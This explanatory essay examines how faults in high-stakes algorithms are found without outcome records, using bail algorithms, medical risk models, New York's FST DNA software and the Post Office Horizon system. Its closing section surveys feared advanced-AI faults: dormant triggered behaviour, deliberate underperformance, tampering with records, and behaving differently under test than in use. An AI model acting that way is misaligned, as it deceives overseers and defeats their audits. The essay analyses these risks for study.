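Economists have tried to estimate the missing outcomes. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) imagine a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone, so that the failure rate among the people released would be close to the rate for all defendants. No such judge exists, so they measure how the failure rate changes from strict judges to lenient ones and extend the trend. In the hypothetical court, the strict judge released 60% of defendants, of whom 16.7% failed, and the lenient judge released 90%, of whom 24.2% failed. A straight line through these two points reaches about 27%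 at full release, close to the true 26%. With real judges, the accuracy of the estimate depends on whether the trend continues beyond the most lenient judge, where there are no outcomes to check it against.

Arnold and colleagues applied this method to New York City and found that judges released white defendants at a rate 6.8 percentage points higher than Black defendants. By their most conservative estimate, 4.2 points of that gap (62%) remained between defendants who were equally likely to miss court or be rearrested. The method also works on software. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024), the same three economists report that conventional bail algorithms learn only from released defendants, and that correcting for this made the predictions more accurate and removed the discrimination they had measured.

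### Randomising the advice

Researchers can avoid relying on differences between judges if they control in which cases a judge sees the algorithm's output. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. The Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on age and criminal history, is used to recommend either releasing an arrested person on a signature or requiring cash bail. A judge received the recommendation in randomly selected cases and made the final decision in every case.

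Outcomes were still missing for people who did not get a signature release, yet the trial could measure whether the advice changed the judge's error rate. To see how, let *q* be the share of defendants who would fail if released, *m* the share whom the judge releases and who then fail, and *d* the share whom the judge does not release. The judge has correctly held back *q* − *m* of the defendants, so the share wrongly held back is *d* − (*q* − *m*). Adding the two kinds of mistake gives

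*m* + *d* − (*q* − *m*) = 2*m* + *d* − *q*

Nobody knows *q*, but random assignment makes it the same, apart from chance, in the cases with the advice and the cases without it, so it cancels when the researchers subtract one error rate from the other. The formula treats a wrong detention and a wrong release as equally bad. A court could weight them differently, and D'Amour points out that in lending, the lender loses money on a default, while a wrong refusal mostly hurts the applicant.

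The advice made no difference to the judge's error rate in Dane County. The judge's decisions matched it in about 75% of cases when it was available and 70% when it was not. Researchers can only put bounds on how the score would have done alone, because it never made the decisions. The bounds were informative because the score was harsher than the judge. In 21% of the cases without advice, the score would have required cash bail where the judge released the defendant on a signature, and those people's outcomes were on record. The judge was harsher than the score in only 9% of them. Decisions based on the score alone had a significantly higher error rate than the judge's for missed court dates and for violent crime, and they tended to require bail from people who would have caused no trouble.

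Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, reached a conclusion much more favorable to the algorithm. In the bail system they studied, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The two findings come from different methods, and one covers the score's decisions overall while the other covers only the cases where a judge overrode it. Together they suggest that there is no general answer to whether a score beats a judge.

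Medicine has selective labels too. Doctors don't learn the result of a test they never order, but public-health statistics may show how common the disease is. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, studied breast cancer in 54,746 British women aged 45 or younger. About 51% had a mammogram within ten years, and 3% of those were diagnosed with cancer. National figures put the rate among all such women at about 2%. Tested women account for about 1.5 percentage points of that, so the rate among untested women must be roughly 1%. The researchers combined the national rate with an assumption that some traits affect who gets tested only through the risk of disease. An audit based on the national rate is reliable only if that rate is accurate and applies to the same kind of people. There is no equivalent figure for how often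 jailed defendants would have reoffended if released.

### The asthma rule

Selective labels leave some outcomes visibly missing from the record. But in a pneumonia project of the mid-1990s, every patient's outcome was recorded, and the data still supported a wrong conclusion.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project in which several research teams trained models to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, the kind of weighted sum that Epic used in its first sepsis model. One team used a less accurate method that produced rules a person could read, and one of those rules gave patients with asthma a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

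Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule accurately described the data: pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients. This was because the hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which was very effective. A model that used this pattern to decide who could safely go home would have sent home some of the most vulnerable patients without the intensive care they needed.

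The model would have passed an outcome audit. Suppose 20% of asthma patients would die without intensive care and 5% die with it. A model that gives them a 5% risk would match the hospital's records exactly, and would match those of another hospital that treats asthma the same way. A repaired model that gives them a 20% risk would look badly wrong. In external validation, which revealed the sepsis alarm's failings, the dangerous model would have scored better than the safe one.

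Since the rule-based model had learned the asthma pattern, the researchers assumed that the neural networks had too. They could have fixed that problem by removing asthma from the inputs or retraining without those patients, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had found. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get aggressive care, and a neural network might have learned that pregnancy protects against pneumonia. The project chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could see the weight on asthma and change it.

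If the more accurate model would have identified more of the patients at risk, the cautious choice may also have led to deaths, and nobody can tell how many. Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues showed that it is sometimes possible to use a model doctors can inspect without giving up much accuracy. Their model adds up a separate curve for each input, plus a few for pairs of inputs, so a doctor can look at each curve and redraw it. On 14,199 pneumonia patients from the original project, it had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, an opaque method. It had again learned to predict lower risk for patients with asthma. It had also learned to do so for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the 1990s team had not noticed.

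### What the readers had to know

Readers had to know that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia to recognize the asthma rule as a mistake, and they had to know how hospitals treated such patients to explain it. Neither fact was in the model. Where the researchers lacked that kind of knowledge, they could see the model's reasoning but could not fully explain it. Caruana and colleagues only suspected that early, aggressive care explained the patterns for lung disease and chest pain, and they recommended further investigation before anyone edited the model. They also found that the risk of death jumped at ages 67 and 86. They thought the first jump might be connected to retirement and health insurance, but they could not tell whether the second came from doctors treating the very old differently or from the model itself.

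Caruana told the North Carolina Medical Journal that every machine-learning model trained on medical data has learned about half a dozen patterns that are true in the data but wrong for the model's purpose. This is his impression and not a count, though he has been looking for such patterns since the 1990s. He thinks clinicians need to be involved from the start to recognise them. He also described a problem that reading the model cannot fix. If a hospital gives aspirin to every patient with a certain heart condition, its data contains no untreated patients with that condition, so no model trained on it can learn what aspirin does.

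The pneumonia case partly counters the claim that people find faults only by comparing predictions with outcomes. People reading the model found this fault by comparing a rule with medical knowledge, and the outcome records had created it. But nobody had yet used the models on patients, so this was not a fault in a deployed system. The model was also small, with 46 inputs. In the same paper, the researchers trained a readable model on hospital readmissions with nearly 4,000 inputs, and they examined its six most important reasons for each of three patients instead of reading the whole model.

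### Predictions that make themselves true

Doctors in the pneumonia data gave extra care to patients whose danger the model would have underestimated. A worse problem arises when a model's prediction of a poor outcome leads doctors to give less care, because the patient's decline then seems to confirm the prediction.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients who are likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model gives them poor odds and the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to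 radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the people it was helping.

Suppose the hospital treats patients only if the model gives them more than a 50% chance of surviving six months.

| Tumour | Patients | Predicted survival | Alive when all were treated | Alive when the model decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow-growing | 100 | 60% | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing | 100 | 40% | 40 | 20 |
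| All | 200 | 50% | 100 | 80 |

After the change, 20 more people are dead at six months, but the model's AUC has risen because it ranks patients better. Before the change, 100 patients survived and 100 died, which makes 10,000 pairs of one survivor and one patient who died. The model ranks 3,600 pairs correctly and ties on 4,800, so its AUC is 0.60, with each tie counting as half. Afterwards, 80 survive and 120 die, which makes 9,600 pairs. The model ranks 4,800 correctly and ties on 4,000, so its AUC is 0.71. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that its model had improved.

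The paper's proof covers a simple setting with one treatment, one yes-or-no outcome and one yes-or-no fact about each patient. The old policy treated everyone or no one, the new policy treats one group and not the other, and the mix of patients stays the same. If doctors treat the patients with the better predicted outcome, and the treatment harms neither group, the model's AUC cannot fall after deployment. The model still does harm if the hospital used to treat everyone and the treatment was helping the group that lost it. The model's accuracy on the old data does not matter, so even a successful external validation before deployment offers no protection. In simulations, the AUC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects.

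Recorded outcomes can also make a good model look faulty. Doctors often treat the patients at highest risk, for example by giving cholesterol-lowering drugs to people likely to have a heart attack. If the drugs work, some of the people the model ranked highest never have the heart attack, and the model's AUC falls. A hospital that withdrew a model whenever its AUC dropped might withdraw one that was saving lives.

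In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check would show that something had changed, because the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 20% did. But successfully preventing heart attacks also makes a model poorly calibrated, so the auditor would still have to find out whether the change was good or bad. A common response to poor calibration is to update the model on recent data. The updated model would predict 20% survival for these patients, the hospital would go on withholding radiotherapy, and the predictions would then match the records.

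Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, if a model is well calibrated on the old data and remains so once doctors act on it, using it has not changed outcomes for any group of patients. Either a group's treatment stayed the same, or it changed but had no effect on them. Otherwise their outcomes would have shifted and the old predictions would no longer fit. A hospital that wants a model to improve its decisions should therefore expect the model's original predictions to become wrong. The proofs do not yet cover models with many inputs or hospitals whose past treatment varied from patient to patient, which include most real cases. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave these to future work.

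### Trials of the decision rule

Medical researchers have a well-established way to detect this kind of harm: they test the decision rule instead of the prediction. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, which randomly assigns caregivers to have access to the model or not and compares how their patients fare. In the radiotherapy example, 50% of patients would survive six months without the model and 40% with it. Detecting that difference reliably would take nearly 400 patients in each arm by the usual sample-size formula, and more if patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is cheaper, but other things at the hospital may have changed at the same time.

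The reply is sound, and it limits what the self-fulfilling examples prove. The examples show that monitoring accuracy is not enough, but outcome records can still expose the harm if researchers randomise first. Hospitals often skip that step. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency on monitoring AI after deployment focuses on predictive performance.

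A trial also needs an outcome that can be recorded in both arms, and some decisions prevent this. When a patient is in a coma after a cardiac arrest, doctors who expect no recovery may withdraw life support. The patient then dies, and nobody learns whether the doctors were right. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) treats such cases as a form of selective labels. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) argues that the usual corrections are hard to defend here, because the doctors' forecast determines which outcomes are recorded, and the model is supposed to support that same forecast. The forecast may also depend on things doctors notice at the bedside but don't record. The study uses experts' judgement of what would have happened. This is probably the best available substitute, but an audit based on it measures agreement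 with experts and cannot show that they are too pessimistic. Researchers could still randomise which doctors see a model's forecast and compare overall survival, but a death after withdrawal would not show whether the forecast for that patient was right.

Selective records and self-fulfilling predictions can also occur together. A bank's credit model affects how applicants behave and determines whose repayments the bank sees. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows mathematically that retraining on accepted applicants alone can be a mistake. In one of its examples, the error measured on those applicants keeps falling as the model's setting approaches its limit, so a bank that tried to minimise this error would push the setting to that limit, whether or not that suited applicants as a whole.

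### Can explanations of opaque models do the same job?

The pneumonia researchers could read the whole model. A neural network that interprets X-rays has millions of weights and no rules to read, so developers often use post hoc explanations, methods applied after training to indicate what a model relied on. The best-known methods produce a heat map of the parts of an image that most affected the answer. If such a map could expose a fault as the asthma rule did, hospitals could use the more accurate model and still catch its hidden mistakes.

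Faults like the asthma one occur in image models. One network trained to detect hip fractures relied on the type of scanner that took the picture. Researchers call this a spurious correlation, meaning that a feature goes along with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations expose such shortcuts. They trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and planted a false clue in the training data. The clue was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. For example, they put a hospital tag on all the hand X-rays of young children. They counted a model as faulty only if adding the clue to a new image switched its answer to the class paired with that clue more than 85%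 of the time, and as sound only if this happened less than 10% of the time. The researchers therefore knew which models were faulty and why.

Researchers tested three methods: heat maps, a measure of how much a model relies on a concept the user names, and a list of the training images that most influenced an answer. When the tester knew about the hospital tag and supplied an image containing it, the heat maps highlighted the tag, but they also tended to highlight it in models that did not depend on it. The methods mostly missed the blurred background, even the one that looks for a named concept. When the tester did not know what to look for, the methods gave no reliable sign of a fault.

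A second experiment tested how people use the explanations. In it, 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers told some of them that the model might rely on false clues.

| Explanation shown with the faulty model | Median rating, no warning | Median rating, warned |
| --- | --- | --- |
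| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Reliance on named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more doubtful, but without a warning the typical participant moved only from "probably" to undecided. The only group to reject the faulty model had both a warning and a method that tested for named concepts. The pneumonia researchers would have been in a similar position to that group if someone had told them beforehand to check asthma. The experiment was limited because participants judged dog breeds and were not experts in a field where they might have noticed something odd.

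*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, published later in 2022, argues more hopefully that some types of explanation may reveal a false clue that nobody knows about, and proposes a way to score any type on whether it can. The two results are compatible if a statistic can detect differences between explanations of faulty and sound models that a person looking at a single heat map does not notice.

Clinicians did no better in a randomised trial that Jabbour and colleagues published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. In the trial, 457 US hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from case descriptions. On their own, they were right 73% of the time. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they also saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, and by 9.1 points when those predictions came with heat maps that should have revealed that the model relied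 on the wrong features. The difference between the two falls could be due to chance. The explanations did not protect the clinicians, even though they had the medical knowledge that the dog-breed participants lacked.

Both experiments tested explanations of single predictions, which may be the main reason these explanations did worse than the asthma rule. The rule covered all patients with asthma, and a doctor could see at a glance that it was false. A heat map shows only which parts of one image influenced the model's prediction, so a clinician has to work out the model's general behaviour from many such maps, usually while diagnosing patients.

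## How were faults found where no later outcome could settle the matter?

People found the fault in the pneumonia models before the models were in use. A better test of whether people can find faults without outcome records is a deployed system whose errors no later event would have exposed. Prosecutors relied on two such systems in criminal cases. One was a program that New York City's crime laboratory used to weigh DNA evidence, and the other was an accounting system that showed money missing from the UK Post Office's branches.

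### Weighing a mixture of DNA

When several people have handled a gun, a swab of it picks up a mixture of their DNA, often in tiny amounts. The test may miss part of one person's DNA or pick up stray fragments from elsewhere, and nobody can be sure how many people contributed. Laboratories used to dismiss many such samples as too ambiguous. New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner built the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) to interpret them and began using it in 2011. ProPublica reported in 2017 that the office's laboratory estimated it had used FST in about 1,350 cases over five and a half years. About 50 other jurisdictions also sent it samples.

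Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, explain what the program calculated. Its output was a likelihood ratio:

LR = Pr(E | Hp) / Pr(E | Hd)

Here E is the test result, Hp is the prosecution's hypothesis that the defendant's DNA is in the mixture, and Hd is the defence's hypothesis that it is not. A ratio above 1 supports the prosecution and a ratio below 1 supports the defence. FST computed a ratio at each of 15 places in the genome, called loci, and multiplied the 15 ratios together. It did this four times, using the frequency of each DNA variant among Asian, Black, Caucasian and Hispanic people, and the laboratory reported the lowest of the four results. Ratios from 1 to 10 were labelled "limited" support, those up to 100 "moderate", those up to 1,000 "strong" and anything higher "very strong".

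In the federal case against Kevin Johnson, police found two guns in socks beside a refrigerator in his ex-girlfriend's apartment. FST gave a ratio of 156 for one gun and 66 million for the other. A ratio of 156 means that the test result is 156 times more probable if Johnson's DNA is in the mixture than if it is not. It does not mean that the odds are 156 to 1 that he touched the gun. If the other evidence had put the odds that his DNA was in the mixture at 1 to 1,000, the test result would raise them to 156 to 1,000, a probability of about 13%.

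### Why a verdict is not ground truth

Nobody can go back and see who touched the gun, and the verdict is a poor substitute because it is not independent of the software. Jurors hear the ratio before they decide, and defendants may plead guilty because of it. If an auditor compared FST's ratios with convictions, a program that persuaded juries would look accurate even if it was not. Guilt is also a separate question from whether someone touched the gun, since a guilty person may have left no DNA on it and an innocent one may have handled it on another day.

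A laboratory can get around part of this by making its own DNA mixtures, so that it knows whose DNA is in each sample. New York's laboratory did this in its validation study, which used 439 mixtures from two or three people. The state's forensic science commission relied on that study when it approved FST. But some of the objects that volunteers handled also carried DNA from people outside the study, although staff had cleaned some of them with bleach and ethanol beforehand.

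Knowing who contributed to a mixture does not establish the correct likelihood ratio. If FST reports 156 for somebody who contributed, the ratio is on the correct side of 1, but knowing the contributors would not reveal that it should have been 15. Matthews and colleagues note that specialists generally accept there is no "ground truth" for likelihood ratios, even in samples of known composition. Technicians cannot check the arithmetic by hand either, because the calculation is too complex, which is why the laboratory needed software, according to Clarkson University's *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System*. Trust in FST therefore depended on the published method being sound and the program following it.

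### Five years of refusals

Defence lawyers could read the published method but not the source code, which the laboratory said was proprietary. The laboratory also withheld the working software and the development records, even when lawyers offered to accept a protective order barring their experts from sharing what they saw. After litigation in one case, it agreed to produce the validation data in 2012, but on paper, so the defence team had to scan the pages and transcribe part of them.

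Almost every judge admitted FST's results, but Mark Dwyer, a state judge in Brooklyn, excluded them from two cases in 2014. In 2016 Valerie Caproni, the federal judge in the Johnson case, became the first to order the laboratory to give the defence the code. Nathaniel Adams, a computer scientist at a forensics firm in Ohio, then carried out the first outside review.

Adams found a function that the laboratory had not described in its publications or testimony. At each locus, the function added up the frequencies of all the variants found in the sample. If the total reached 97% in any of the four population groups, the program left that locus out of the calculation. Totals above 100% should be impossible, but errors in the testing process do produce them, and Matthews and colleagues describe the function as a workaround. Once Adams had the code, he did not have to guess what the function did,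 because the programmers had explained it in a comment above it.

Dropping one locus can change which side the evidence favours. Suppose that 14 loci together give a ratio of 50. The defendant carries a rare variant at the fifteenth that is missing from the sample, so the ratio there is 0.01. The full calculation gives 50 × 0.01 = 0.5, which slightly favours the defence. If the frequencies of the other variants at that locus add up to 97%, the program drops the locus and reports 50, which the laboratory would have called moderate support for the prosecution. The function could also drop a locus that counted against the defendant.

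Eugene Lien, a technical leader at the laboratory, said in a 2017 affidavit that soon after FST went into use in early 2011, he and his colleagues discovered a problem in its mathematics that could skew results. They took it offline and had parts of it rewritten. They ran a "performance check" on the new version, but did not repeat the full validation or tell the state commission, and by July 2011 they were using it on cases again. Lien argued that the commission did not need to know because the change had not affected the method.

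### What the hidden function changed

After ProPublica applied to the court, Caproni lifted her protective order in October 2017 and ProPublica published the code. Matthews and colleagues could then run the program themselves. They made a second copy with the function switched off, to imitate the original version, and ran the laboratory's 439 mixtures through both. The function dropped data from 104 of the mixtures (24%).

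They compared each mixture with the people who had contributed to it. They then compared each of 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 non-contributors, who stood in for innocent defendants. The counts below come from their results. An answer counts as wrong if the ratio was on the wrong side of 1.

| | True contributors | Non-contributors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons | 1,245 | 28,000 |
| Wrong with the function off | 255 | 23 |
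| Wrong with the function on | 257 | 23 |
| Became wrong when the function was on | 3 | 5 |
| Became right when the function was on | 1 | 5 |

One of the five non-contributors whose result became wrong had started at a ratio of exactly 1, which favours neither side.

Overall error rates hardly changed, so a laboratory that compared them before and after the modification could have concluded that nothing had happened. An outside expert who had only the validation results would have had no reason to suspect a hidden function. But results for individual people did change. For some non-contributors, the ratio switched from evidence against their having contributed to evidence that they had. Among ratios between 0.001 and 1,000, where the evidence is least decisive, the label changed in 17.5% of the comparisons with true contributors and 39% of those with non-contributors.

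By the published counts, the function moved the labels of non-contributors towards the defence 73 times and towards the prosecution 43 times. Matthews and colleagues saw no sign of a deliberate attempt to harm defendants, but they did see a willingness to make sloppy repairs. The laboratory maintained that FST was reliable and that Adams's criticisms were cosmetic. The error totals give that some support, but Lien's argument still fails, because a program that discards data under a rule missing from its published method is no longer following that method.

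The review could not establish that the method itself was right. For example, most programs of this type assume that the people in a mixture are unrelated, and lawyers have questioned whether this assumption holds when the suspects come from a small, closely related community. A program can implement a bad method correctly, and reading its code will not reveal the problem unless the reader already doubts the method.

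For about five years, between the 2011 rewrite and Adams's review, defendants could not know whether the function had affected their cases. The laboratory stopped using FST at the start of 2017, before the public could see the code.

### An accounting system as its own witness

FST's code could be compared with a published method, but subpostmasters, who run local post office branches under contract, had only the figures on a screen. The figures came from Horizon, a computer system that the Post Office began installing in its branches in about September 1999. Fujitsu designed and ran Horizon through a company it later absorbed.

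*Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019), from the subpostmasters' later court case, describes how a branch kept its accounts. At the start of each four- or five-week trading period, the cash and stock in the branch were supposed to match Horizon's figures. Horizon then recorded every sale and every delivery of cash or stock, and used these to calculate what the branch should hold at the end. The subpostmaster counted what was there and, if there was less money than Horizon had calculated, had to make up the difference or ask for time to pay.

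The cash count was real, but the figure it had to match came only from Horizon. Suppose a customer pays a £100 electricity bill in cash and a fault records the payment twice. The drawer gains £100 but Horizon expects £200, so £100 appears to be missing. The shortfall would be the same if Horizon had recorded the payment correctly and the subpostmaster had pocketed the cash.

Double-entry bookkeeping has guarded against errors since the fourteenth century. Each transaction goes into two lists so that the totals always balance, and a slip in one list upsets the balance. *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019) quotes Robert Worden, the Post Office's expert, who explained this method and added that any accounting system also needs occasional checks against "external reality", such as counting the stock. The duplicated bill payment would pass the balance check,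 because Horizon would record an extra £100 of cash and an extra £100 owed to the electricity company. If the fault had duplicated the sale of a book of stamps, the subpostmaster might have noticed one book too many on the shelf, but a bill payment involves no stock to count.

Some independent records existed elsewhere. The electricity company would know how many payments it was due, and the Post Office could issue a correction to a branch's accounts. But experts for both sides agreed that the Post Office had data subpostmasters could not see, and that errors in client companies' data had caused discrepancies. One subpostmaster, Adrees Latif, told the court that he had checked his branch's CCTV to make sure he had carried out a transaction correctly.

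From 2000 to 2013, the Post Office prosecuted people in England and Wales using Horizon's figures as proof that money was missing. Convictions based on those figures were not independent evidence that the figures were correct. More than 700 branch managers were convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*.

The Post Office could perhaps have spotted a problem by checking whether total reported shortfalls rose sharply as branches switched to Horizon. A sharp rise would have been a warning but not proof of a fault, because new software might also catch thefts that paper accounts had missed.

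### What the support staff had written down

Fujitsu's support staff had been recording Horizon's faults all along in a Known Error Log, a searchable set of notes on their internal website, so that whoever took the next call about a problem could recognise it and know what to do. An operations manual from January 2001 describes how staff created entries from the symptoms users reported and maintained them even after a fault was fixed. Their support tickets, called PEAKs, gave a timeline of the work on each problem and sometimes recorded the sums of money involved.

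One example from this material is the Callendar Square bug. A Fujitsu witness accepted that it had probably been present since Horizon's launch in 2000, although staff identified it only in 2005. It affected at least 30 branches. According to a document from the time, the problem "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks".

*Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (Fraser, 2019), which accompanied the High Court's December 2019 judgment, lists 29 entries covering 1999 to 2018. Seven either had no effect on branch accounts or concerned a separate question about errors in Horizon's data. The other 22 could make a branch's figures wrong. One entry covers faults introduced by earlier repairs, a problem Horizon may have shared with FST.

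Jason Coyne, the subpostmasters' expert, used the error log to find and investigate these bugs. Worden accepted 11 of them in his written evidence and found some himself in a sample of the same log, which he called "a rich source of evidence". Both experts started from notes in which the people who maintained Horizon had already described the faults, so neither had to deduce them from the accounts or reconstruct them from the code.

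The records had gaps. Tickets usually ended when the developers finished their work, so they seldom showed whether anyone had repaid a branch. Some Fujitsu staff had privileged access to the database that held branch data, and Fujitsu began logging that access only in October 2009. Until 2015 the logs recorded when these users signed in or out, but not what they did. The experts agreed that such gaps, together with the system's size, usually made it hard to say that a particular thing had never happened.

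### How a lawsuit got at the logs

In 2017 the Post Office told the court that the error log was irrelevant to the dispute and outside its control. Its pleadings described the log as advice on minor problems, often too trivial to need a system-wide repair. Fujitsu had told it so, but both claims were wrong. The Post Office's contract with Fujitsu entitled it to "full and accurate records" of the service, and Fraser found that the log appeared to be a comprehensive record of every defect Fujitsu knew about.

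The two sides never had to resolve the argument about control at that first hearing, because the Post Office's barrister suggested letting Coyne inspect the log at Fujitsu's premises. What followed took more than a year:

1. In May 2018 the claimants received most of the log entries that they would use at the trial.
2. Coyne noticed that the entries referred to PEAKs, which he had not known about, and the claimants asked for them in July. The Post Office's solicitors disclosed over 218,000 on 27 September, two weeks before the experts' reports were due.
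3. On 31 May 2019, one working day before Coyne gave evidence, more tickets arrived. The Post Office's lawyers said that Fujitsu had found a forgotten database more than ten years old. The next day the court saw that one of the new tickets dated from August 2018.
4. In the autumn of 2019, after the trial, Fujitsu admitted that earlier versions of log entries still existed, having previously said that it had not kept them. There were about 5,000.

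By then the Post Office's view of the log had changed. In *GLO*, an internal email about the late disclosure, Foat (2019) called the log entries "key documents" in the trial. Fraser wrote that neither the experts nor the court would have known the extent of the bugs if nobody had challenged Fujitsu's account of the entries.

The two sides also disagreed about what counted as harm. Worden distinguished "lasting" effects on branch accounts from "transient" ones, which the Post Office later corrected. The Post Office used this distinction to argue that nine of the bugs it accepted, including Callendar Square, had, or potentially had, only a transient effect. Fraser rejected the distinction as artificial. A subpostmaster had to settle the account at the end of every trading period, and a correction could take months. Worden also estimated that bugs could explain at most 0.4% of the claimants'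 losses, and later gave a second estimate of 0.6%. If such an estimate relies on counting faults in the surviving records, it will miss any fault whose record has been lost.

### Who knew, and when

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), which had the power to demand evidence, found in the first volume of its final report that some Fujitsu employees had discovered before the launch that Horizon could show gains or losses that had not occurred. Some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known the same about the version in use until 2010, yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Faults continued in the version that replaced it. The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, had assumed that the version in use since 2017 was more robust, but he is less sure after hearing from Fujitsu and current postmasters.

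This evidence came from a much larger search than would be possible in any court case. By the time the first volume appeared, 298 witnesses had given evidence in person and the inquiry had disclosed around 274,604 documents, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's summary. The volumes on who was responsible have not yet been published. In July 2026 Williams said his final report was some months away, and police have been focusing on 15 suspects.

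Subpostmasters had been complaining about Horizon almost since it arrived. The magazine Computer Weekly published seven of their stories in May 2009, and a campaign group formed the same year. According to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*, the Post Office dismissed its independent investigators, Second Sight, in 2015 and spent more than £100 million of public money fighting the subpostmasters' legal case. About 555 people joined the lawsuit. According to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*, the redress schemes had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 claimants by 30 September 2026. The government has since announced an investigation into the software that some branches used before Horizon.

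Fujitsu's staff therefore knew of the fault before it did any damage, but Coyne did not inspect the log until about 19 years after the first installations, and the judgment came after about 20. It took most of that time to get the people who held the records to admit what was in them.

Complaints, lawyers and whistleblowers also exposed faults in several benefit and grading systems, including Australia's Robodebt scheme, the Dutch childcare benefits system and the algorithm that set A-level grades in England in 2020.

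### How much of the claim is left

FST shows that people can find faults in deployed high-stakes algorithms without comparing predictions with later outcomes. Adams found the function by comparing the code with the published method, without any case in which FST had given a wrong answer. Matthews and colleagues later measured the fault using samples with known contributors. Their totals suggest that a test on those samples alone would have missed it.

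Horizon is a less clear-cut case. An accounting system makes no predictions, so it arguably falls outside the claim. The error log also relied partly on real-world checks, because many entries began when a user's cash did not match the screen. But nobody collected those discrepancies and marked them right or wrong against an independent record, as an outcome audit would have required.

The weaker claim, that outcome checks find most faults or find them sooner, is harder to judge from so few cases. The delay was about five years for FST, similar to the four to six years for the sepsis alarm, the health-risk score and COMPAS, but far longer for Horizon. The cases differ more clearly in how the evidence was obtained. The sepsis scores came from a hospital's own files and the COMPAS scores from a public-records request. For FST and Horizon, the organisation holding the evidence was the opposing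 side in a legal dispute, and a judge had to order disclosure or press for it.

That route needs someone with a reason to sue and a suspicion that the system is wrong. The subpostmasters had both. Those who had taken nothing knew that Horizon's figures were wrong, even though they could not prove it. The patients whom the health-risk score passed over did not know it was wrong, so they would have been unlikely to bring such a lawsuit.

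Both discoveries also depended on what other people had written about the system. If the laboratory had not published its method, Adams could have read the same function but could not have shown that it did not belong there. If Fujitsu's staff had kept no log, Coyne would have had to look for faults that nobody had described in a system with more than 100,000 documents and nearly 20,000 recorded software releases.

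## Which faults feared in advanced AI would leave no usable outcome?

FST and Horizon had both been in use for years when outsiders examined them, and Adams and Coyne had code, logs and complaints to work from. Some researchers fear that advanced AI will have faults that leave no such evidence until they have caused harm. These researchers are concerned about large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, and about the more capable successors that companies are building to write software and do research with little supervision.

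Each of the feared faults defeats a different one of the five conditions for an outcome audit, although a real system could combine several.

| Feared fault | Condition that fails | What an auditor would see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very rare or very large harm | Enough cases | No failures, or one that is already a disaster |
| Behaviour that stays dormant until something sets it off | An outcome in time to act on | Good behaviour in every test |
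| Work that people cannot grade | An observable outcome | A plausible answer |
| Deliberate underperformance | Outcomes on record whichever way the system decides | A low score, as from a model without the skill |
| Tampering with the record | A record independent of the system | A clean record |

All of this can happen if a model's behaviour depends on something that differs between the test and real use, even if the model has no intentions in the human sense.

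### Rare harms and the rule of three

Suppose a company sells hospitals an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, to look after their computers. Once in a million tasks, the agent erases the patient records and their backups. A tester wants to know how many tasks it would have to complete without a failure to rule out a fault that common.

Let *p* be the chance of failure on each task. If the tasks are independent, the chance that *n* of them all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The tester can reject any value of *p* that would have made a clean run less than 5% likely, so the limit is where

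(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

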